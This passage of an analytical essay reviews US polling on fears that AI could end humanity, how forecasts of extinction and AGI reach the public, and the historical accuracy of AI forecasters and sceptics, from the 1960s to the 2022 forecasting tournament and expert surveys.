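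Among people aged 30 and over, most of that rise came in the first two years, well before *AI 2027* came out and before anyone publicly resigned from Anthropic. The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 therefore can't be the main reason for their concern. Among adults under 30, concern has kept rising, to 55%. Later events may have mattered more for them, but jobs are an obvious alternative explanation, as the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

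### How likely do people think catastrophe is?

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. That November, the share was 43% of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reported that it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, although AI systems had improved a great deal in the meantime. It rose again during 2025, according to YouGov.

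Liberals and conservatives have also moved apart since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could see the same trend lines and warnings, so something other than the forecasts must explain why only liberals became more worried. One plausible explanation is that a Republican president had sided with rapid development.

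The YouGov question is also ambiguous, because "How concerned are you about the possibility" can mean how worried respondents are overall or how bad they think the outcome would be. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how probable people think extinction is.

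Other pollsters have asked about likelihood more directly, and the results depend heavily on the wording of the answer options. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In mid-September, the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those three groups total 63%, which is the majority in the headline of a news agency story in The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

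Belief in extinction almost certainly did not more than double over the summer. A "moderate risk" of extinction might be 5%, and someone who thinks so would tell The Argument's pollsters that extinction is unlikely. It is fairer to compare the 27% with the 37% who chose one of the top two answers in September, though even "significant risk" needn't mean "likely". Some of the remaining ten-point gap may reflect the alarming news between the polls, and some may come from sampling all adults instead of registered voters, but nobody can separate these effects from the change in wording.

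Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported the highest figure, with 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The question's wording hedged the risk with both "could" and "potentially".

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (YouGov) | April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
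| YouGov (YouGov) | November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | the same | 43% |
| YouGov (MarketingProfs) | November–December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | the same | 36% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First (The Blaze) | September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How large is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
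| Quinnipiac (Quinnipiac University Poll) | September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

The 17% who chose "almost certainly" are hard to take literally. If one adult in six expected AI to destroy humanity, many people would have stopped saving for retirement. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* instead interprets the poll as a sign of deep, general dislike of AI, and warns against treating majority opinion as a proxy for the real risk. That seems right, because a respondent who detests AI has few ways to express it other than picking the strongest answer.

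Wording matters just as much when polls ask what should be done. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in AI development, 31% wanted it to continue unabated, and the rest were unsure. Quinnipiac offered four options in the same month, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over unabated development apparently prefer a slowdown when that is an option. The headline finding of a third September poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), was also that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

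The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. In its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 63% preferred an outright ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban. One could truthfully report either that most voters would choose a ban or that most would prefer another policy, depending on which comparison one cited.

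### Why so few people vote on it

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off that list, so about 2% both thought it likely and prioritised AI, or roughly one in thirteen of those who thought it likely. This also means that around two thirds of the voters who prioritised AI didn't think extinction was likely, so they must care about AI for other reasons.

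AI looks even less important when the question is open-ended. A week later, RMG Research asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue "in just a few words". In the results published by Napolitan News Service (2026), 32% named the economy and 1% the climate, while AI had no category of its own. Some people who worry about AI and jobs may have been counted under "economy", but hardly anyone can have been thinking about extinction.

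Britain seems to be similar. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) looked for signs that his friends' alarm had spread to the wider public. He found that surveys provoke worry when they first remind Britons of AI's dangers, but that AI had not previously featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, which asks people for their concerns without prompting. He concludes that the apocalypse is mostly a preoccupation of elites. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that ordinary people don't bring it up themselves, since someone can think a risk is real and still mention the cost of living first.

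People who worry about human extinction also see likely causes other than AI. When YouGov asked 1,128 Americans in August 2025 to pick up to three, nuclear war was the most common choice at 55%, while 34% chose climate change and 26% a pandemic (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Far fewer people worry about extinction from any technology than about more familiar harms. In a 2026 YouGov survey on technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, but only 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

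The worried majority may be sincere even if they don't rank AI among their issues at election time. Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and brought up *The Terminator* unasked. He also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who feels that way has no reason to make AI a voting issue. An issue can also decide a vote only if the candidates differ on it credibly, and voters see little to choose between the parties on AI. Few respondents in the Associated Press poll thought either party had an advantage on it, and in an NBC News survey reported by The Washington Times (2026), voters trusted neither party to handle it.

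The midterm elections in November support this explanation, because data centres gave people something concrete to vote on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Several winning candidates had made them a central part of their campaigns. The economy was still the top issue in CBS News' national exit poll (2026), followed by the state of democracy.

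Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, expects opinion to move quickly if the danger stops being theoretical. He compares it to abortion, where surveys before 2022 showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The comparison is suggestive, but abortion was already a familiar issue with organised movements on both sides. It also fits job losses much better than extinction, since voters could not respond after an extinction.

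### The public and the experts

The public expects AI abilities to arrive later than experts do, and expects worse effects from them. In August 2024, 23% of US adults thought that AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026). Pew put the same question to about a thousand AI experts, mostly people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences, and 73% expected a positive effect. The public was also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts), and by June 2026 the public figure had reached 71%.

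Experts may be more optimistic about jobs than the public partly because they know more, and partly because their own prospects are better. They have careers in AI and are more likely than a truck driver to share in its gains. Few of them study labour markets. Their expertise is directly relevant to whether a model will soon write good software, but much less so to whether that will leave other people better off.

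Expert and public views on extinction are harder to compare because experts usually give a probability and the public usually picks a phrase. In the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher with that view could choose "moderate risk" in the Politico poll or "not likely" in The Argument's. Neither the 17% who said "almost certainly" nor the many who never mention AI are enough to show whether the public is more or less alarmed than the experts. Asking both groups for a number would be a better test, although many people give round numbers like 50% when they have no idea.

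Fear of extinction also doesn't seem to be confined to people who know little about AI. In YouGov's survey from the end of 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% overall. People's ratings of their own knowledge may be inaccurate, but the result counts against the idea that they would worry less if they learned more.

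Almost all of these figures describe Americans. Pew has polled 24 other countries about AI and found less concern in many of them. A theory of why "the public" distrusts or fears AI therefore has to explain why Americans are unusually concerned. The forecasts alone can't explain this, since anyone who reads English can read them.

### Whom do people trust?

Most Americans have little confidence in the leaders of AI companies, who make the best-known predictions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had not so much trust in them or none at all, including 45% who had none, and only 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of the president's handling of AI.

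A 2026 survey report from the University of Wisconsin–Madison finds that AI itself isn't a polarised issue, but Democrats and Republicans differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. So a forecast from a university could well persuade one party's supporters more than the other's.

All of these questions ask about trust to behave well. None asks whom people would believe about when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, and the two can come apart. You might think a chief executive is greedy and still believe him when he says his product could kill you, because that is an odd thing for a greedy person to make up. (Critics who regard the forecasts as marketing don't find it odd at all.)

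In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted AI leaders. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must hold both views. Most people who distrust AI leaders are therefore also worried about the danger, and for many of them the distrust is probably one reason for the worry. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% said humans who use AI to do harm and 33% said autonomous AI agents. The forecasts that get the most attention are about autonomous agents, so even people who worry about AI are often worried about a different risk from the one those forecasts describe.

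### "Greater than 10 per cent" in the news

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is an example of how a forecast reaches the wider public. He reported that his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him. Wennerberg quotes Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", after which Hubinger gave his personal estimate of the chance as more than 10% within the next decade.

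The two claims cover different periods, though they are easy to confuse. "By the end of the decade" means by about 2030, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Hubinger's figure is compatible with a very small risk before 2030, so it doesn't support Coxon's date. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year. Hubinger almost certainly doesn't think the risk is spread evenly, but the yearly figure would have given readers some idea of the size of the claim.

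Coxon extrapolated from recent progress without giving numbers. In the passage quoted in Singal's *Will AI Kill You?*, he predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and take real power, and said that everyone had witnessed progress in each of these areas and that it wasn't slowing. Hubinger's short statement gave a number, which he called a personal view, but no reference class, model or chain of steps that a reporter could have examined. Both men also appealed to what their colleagues believe, which is evidence of the colleagues' opinions rather than evidence for the forecasts.

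Broadcasters then asked other authorities whether Hubinger's estimate was reasonable. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The Prospect essayist cites this exchange to support his complaint that the press hardly questioned the claims. He thinks journalists assumed that the people who make a technology must know best, and points out that the claims weren't new and that Coxon was a junior researcher.

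The complaint that no basis was given for the 10% is fair. Viewers learned from Hinton's agreement that a famous scientist had a similar intuition, but they would have learned more if someone had asked where the figure came from. Whether Coxon was junior matters less, because a junior employee can accurately report what his colleagues think, and Hinton is not junior.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts the doom forecasts, made a related criticism in a New York Times column that Singal discusses. He argued that the apocalyptic tone of leading AI figures doesn't mean they have seen evidence that others haven't. Many of them belong to the rationalist movement, a community that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and has long assumed that AI will rapidly transform the world.

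Singal replies that critics shouldn't dismiss the forecasters for being a bit odd. He also finds it silly to treat Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as an impartial source of reassurance, since Huang has more reason than anyone to want people calm. Singal is right on both points, but Newport's observation doesn't depend on the forecasters being odd. If someone held a belief before the evidence came in, you can't learn much about the evidence from the fact that they hold it now. To learn anything from Hubinger's 10%, a reader would need to know whether it had changed during his time at Anthropic, and why.

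Wennerberg accepts that the forecasters are sincere and asks why they struggle to convince others of it. When he brought up the gap between extinction activists and other critics of AI at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, the audience laughed. He blames the forecasters' tone. Hubinger mentioned possible human extinction as if it were a fun little fact, and others hedge it with dry qualifications. Most people who believed in a sizeable chance of extinction next year would be terrified, he says, so when researchers discuss it calmly and with charts, the public doubts that they mean it. Nobody accuses the protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates of pretending, although many people think they are mad.

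This is psychologically plausible, though he offers only anecdotes. Forecasters would also face criticism either way, because if they showed more fear, other critics would call them hysterical. Their tone doesn't affect whether the number is right.

News coverage quickly moved from the forecast to opinions about it. Politico was polling by 13 September, and The Blaze reported "at least a moderate risk" as more than half of Americans believing that AI platforms could wipe out humanity. In Britain, a group of peers, MPs and a bishop warned the Prime Minister that AI could kill everyone in a decade, and asked for a law against superintelligence. Yet the public's general opinion of AI barely changed. At the end of September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. People may have become more afraid of extinction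 without changing their minds about AI in everyday life, or they may have already made up their minds.

### Do forecasts change minds?

Experiments can test how forecasts affect public opinion by randomly assigning people to see different messages. Polls taken before and after a news story can't isolate the story's effect, because too much else happens in between.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used this method to test a common criticism, which Stilgoe shares, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025, they report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits.

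The extinction headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In every condition, people worried more about the present harms. They answered the survey straight after reading a few headlines, so the results may not hold in other settings.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. Stilgoe, though, is mainly worried about regulators, whose time is limited. Survey respondents can say they are very concerned about every risk, but a parliamentary committee that spends months on superintelligence has less time for privacy. The experiments don't measure how large that effect is.

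For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed about 2,400 US adults in 2024. They told some that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060. The nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs to automation, but made little difference to when they thought such losses would come or to their support for policies like retraining and a basic income.

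The dates differed by more than thirty years, which is about as strong a version of this treatment as one could design. If a gap that large hardly affects people, forecasters' disputes over whether a median should be 2028 or 2031 are unlikely to matter to the public. Perhaps people didn't believe the experts, or perhaps they believed them but saw no connection with their own lives, which is how Jain explains voters who expect extinction but prioritise something else. The study also predates the AI incidents of summer 2026, so people might take a near date more seriously now.

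### What missed dates do to trust

Forecasters change their minds in public, and some of their dates will pass without the predicted event. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. Mother Jones describes how the most extreme fear, of a rogue superintelligence, has moved from perhaps a decade away to the next few years. It also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a reasonable chance" of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. If nothing of the kind happens by May 2027, he won't have been wrong, because he only said there was a reasonable chance, but many people will probably remember it as a prediction.

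The studies below give some idea of how this might affect trust, but only by analogy, since none of them tested forecasts about AI.

People trusted figures only slightly less when told they were uncertain, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, published in PNAS in 2020 by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues. This bears on the worry that people will stop listening if forecasters admit how unsure they are. The paper reports five experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only a little. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the figure might be higher or lower,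 while a numerical range hardly reduced trust.

The experiments are mildly encouraging for AI forecasters. Giving a range, like Metaculus's 2028 to 2045, is more honest than giving a single year and may not reduce their credibility much. However, the experiments used narrow ranges for things that somebody had already measured. A reader who sees a seventeen-year range for an event that has never happened might reasonably conclude that the forecaster doesn't know when it will happen.

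The other worry is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because earlier ones came to nothing. The best evidence comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), in which Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornado warnings with casualties. Tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms, and an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12–29% more expected deaths. The correlation could reflect other differences between the areas, but the obvious explanation is that people in areas with more false alarms had stopped taking shelter.

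Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn studied the same problem in the laboratory in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants had to decide each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they paid a large penalty. They received automated advice on when to salt, and the experimenters varied how often it was a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

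The likely reason is that people who are given a probability know the event may not happen. Someone who hears "30% chance of ice" and wakes up to dry roads has no reason to feel misled. Similarly, a forecaster who says "20% by 2028" should lose less trust if the event hasn't happened by then than one who is known only for naming the year. Because its title names a single year, *AI 2027* is more exposed to this loss of trust than its probabilities warrant.

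But the players in the salt experiment found out every morning whether the forecast had been right. After a few dozen nights they could tell a good forecaster from a bad one, much as people who live with tornadoes can. The public will get very few chances to check forecasts about AGI this way, and none to check forecasts of extinction. If a forecast gives an event a 10% chance of happening within ten years and it doesn't happen, people can't tell whether the forecast was correct or nonsense. A correct forecast would have that result nine times out of ten, and they would expect the same result from a nonsense one. They will probably judge forecasters instead by how they behaved when their predicted dates changed, and by smaller predictions whose outcomes are already known.

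## How accurate have forecasters and sceptics been?

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and the best-known early predictions failed. Sceptics often conclude that such forecasts always fail. Every forecast that has come due has been wrong, but that would be true even if human-level AI were going to arrive tomorrow, so the record is weaker evidence against current forecasts than it seems. Better evidence comes from how many experts shared the failed predictions, and how well forecasters and sceptics predicted smaller advances.

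### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon also wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this sentence to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser traced it to 1960 after tracking down the original texts for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016.

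The sentence comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide up work. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where their comparative advantage was greatest, such as manual work in rough surroundings and services that depend on meeting face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, treats that principle as the core of Simon's vision. Simon's forecast about employment was therefore more careful than the quotation suggests, but his claim about what machines would be able to do was wrong in both 1980 and 1985.

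Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. People often attribute this bolder prediction to him, but it may not be his. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article had errors elsewhere. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could roam the moon for months with the right equipment, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

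The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his first guess.

These men were famous but not typical. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, describes in *Michie Survey* a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. By Muehlhauser's account, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. When AI Impacts wrote about the poll in *Michie and overoptimism*, almost three quarters of the answers could still come true. The predictions of 20 to 50 years have since failed too, at least on any demanding definition of human-level AI, but the 42% who expected it to take longer have not been proved wrong.

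Some contemporaries also argued against the optimists and turned out to be right. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than us were "a long way in the future". When Minsky offered at a 1961 panel to bet on what an IBM computer might one day read, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial critique, a 1965 report for RAND called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor, but after reading it he thought it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

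Dreyfus's success doesn't necessarily carry over to today's sceptics. His arguments worked against the programming methods of the 1960s, in which people wrote the rules of thought by hand, whereas today's systems learn from data. He often wrote, however, as if his arguments applied to any digital computer. Other early sceptics were wrong. The librarian Mortimer Taube seems to have argued in 1961 that machine learning was impossible, while admitting that some programs already learned to play checkers.

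### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study the record systematically. It used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

The predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. About a third of the expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, which gives some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected end of life. Their most damaging findings were that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts',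 and that both looked the same as the 15 predictions that had already failed.

Neither of those findings holds up. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset had no column distinguishing experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how a forecaster reached a date, in which one option was "expert authority". As a result, people such as Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were counted as both experts and non-experts, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular forecast. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that this was a mistake.

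Armstrong then redid the analysis with better categories. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, and the difference may reflect selection rather than better information, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that comparing recent predictions with failed ones introduces selection bias. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three groups of ten-year forecasts would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. Ten-year forecasts would then make up half of the failures but only a third of all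 forecasts. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter time horizons than the rest. If recent forecasts have the same time horizons as the failed ones, they must differ from the old forecasts as a whole.

AI Impacts also compared old and new predictions. All six from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median of 30 years, which would be very unlikely if they came from the same distribution as the rest. But predictions from before and after 2000 looked much alike. This similarity is fairly weak evidence against the forecasters. If they were responding to evidence, their answers should have changed as the field changed, but someone can reasonably keep saying "about thirty years" if each year passes without much news.

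According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, public statements give earlier dates than surveys of similar people. People who volunteer a date tend to think it is close, as they did in the 1960s.

### *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*

Critics such as Recht compare AI forecasters with the people who predicted disaster from population growth. The central prediction of biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) was that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" in the 1970s (quoted in Cambridge University Press, 2017). Ehrlich added that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. Later editions changed the date to the 1980s, but starvation on that scale did not happen in either decade.

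The failure did Ehrlich little harm. According to Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost*, Johnny Carson gave him a full hour of *The Tonight Show* in February 1970. A writer at Econlib (2014) remarks that few people have done so well by being so wrong. But a false alarm about catastrophe can harm other people, as this one did. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* links Ehrlich's book to a wave of repression around the world.

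Ehrlich was right that the world's population would keep growing. It was about 3.5 billion when he wrote and is more than 8 billion now. He was wrong that this growth would lead to mass starvation, because farmers learned to grow much more food. The comparison therefore counts more against forecasts of catastrophe than against forecasts of capability. AI systems could improve exactly as the charts suggest, and people might still find ways to prevent the predicted disaster.

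*The Limits to Growth*, which Donella Meadows and colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome in 1972, reported runs of a computer model called World3 under various assumptions about resources, technology and policy. In the "standard run", where people carry on as before, industrial output and food per person peak in the early twenty-first century and then collapse, and population falls later. Meadows and her colleagues expected growth to reach its limits within a hundred years, or by 2072. The book also includes a table of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing, which many people misremember as a prediction that gold and oil would run out before 2000.

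In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared the model with thirty years of data and found that the standard run matched well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that the data best fitted two other versions, and growth stops in both. One assumes more resources and still ends in collapse, while in the other new technology softens the decline.

The book hasn't failed, but it hasn't passed its main test. Two scenarios with very different endings fit the past about equally well, so a good fit before the turning point doesn't show which ending is coming. AI forecasters have the same problem. A curve that has matched every model release so far is good evidence about the next release, but much weaker evidence about what happens when AI systems take over AI research.

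The cases also differ in ways that favour the AI forecasters. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build the AGI that these forecasters predict, whereas nobody was trying to cause the famine that Ehrlich predicted. Ehrlich also pushed his date back as it passed, while Kokotajlo's group has moved its dates both earlier and later, well before they arrived, and has said which evidence changed its mind.

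### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that have resolved. The AI questions were about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

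| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| MATH score as high as the one reached | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| MMLU score as high as the one reached | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| QuALITY score as high as the one reached | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
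| CO₂ captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters, who had the best records, did very badly. However, their errors may be closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Language models improved at all of these tasks together, so anyone who underestimated the models in general would have missed all four outcomes.

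Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. They expected cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The tournament therefore doesn't show that bold technological forecasts are generally more or less accurate than cautious ones.

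Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This counts against the view that extrapolation is naive compared with expert judgement. However, the choice of questions somewhat favoured the simple rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

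### A scenario and a wall

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year story of how AI would develop. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well, and contrasts it with the superforecasters' figure of 2.3%. The *AI 2027* team credits Kokotajlo with predicting models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on the export of AI chips.

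His own team compiled that list of successes, and the story also contains misses. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta had a system at roughly that level in 2022. His predictions about society have been less accurate than those about technology. He expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which may be happening, but not on the scale he described.

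One good scenario is also limited evidence of skill, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and we mostly hear about the one who did well. Recht's view of such scenarios as company plans explains some of the successes. But the superforecasters of 2022 could read about the companies' ambitions as easily as Kokotajlo could, and they still gave the Olympiad result almost no chance. Forecasters still need judgement to decide which corporate promises will come true.

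Several prominent sceptics did worse than the superforecasters. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay on the method behind nearly all current AI. He argued that bigger neural networks would not produce reliable reasoning, and that AI needed to combine them with older methods that manipulate symbols. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and the Olympiad result came within three and a half years of the essay. A year after Marcus's essay, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors suggested in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT might misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". Readers typed it into ChatGPT and got the right answer. Another example is Pinker's guess that larger models would keep failing at simple arithmetic about trophies.

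Marcus can defend a narrower claim. Developers didn't rely on size alone, the most impressive mathematical results of 2026 depend on proof-checking software, which does manipulate symbols, and language models still make things up. But most readers probably took "hitting a wall" to mean that progress was about to stop or slow sharply, and it did neither. The phrase has no date or measure, so it is as hard to grade as Benaich's "AGI 2027".

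These failures count against particular claims about capability. They say little about the scepticism of Narayanan or Williams, who expect capabilities to keep rising.

### How the experts moved

The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues was one of a series in which AI Impacts asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. According to the research group Convergence Analysis, the year by which respondents gave it a 50% chance of existing was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In these surveys, the expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24.

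The jump in 2023 came just after the release of ChatGPT, so researchers had probably seen something they hadn't expected. Changing their forecasts was to their credit, but it also means the earlier ones were poor. The exact year they give now deserves little weight, since a surprise could move their last date by thirteen years. Individual experts have moved even further. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, used to say that human-level AI would take "decades to centuries", but in 2023 he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

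Forecasts haven't always moved in the same direction. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 550 experts, whose combined forecast was 2040. The AI Impacts survey a decade later gave 2047. Comparing medians across surveys is risky because the respondents differ. Some in the earlier survey were reached at a conference on AGI, so the later date doesn't mean that anyone became more pessimistic.

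The wording of survey questions is an even bigger problem. AI Impacts told respondents that high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asked about the "full automation of labor", which happens when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that respondents put full automation more than sixty years later in all three surveys, and as late as 2164 in the 2022 survey.

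Deployment shouldn't explain the gap, because the survey told people to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. Many respondents may have ignored the instruction, because "automation" suggests actual factories and offices. Or a list of tasks may make people think of test scores, while an occupation makes them think of a surgeon or a plumber. Either way, the two answers can't both be good forecasts of what the questions describe, and the choice between them matters far more than the thirteen-year shift that made the news.

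### From test scores to catastrophe

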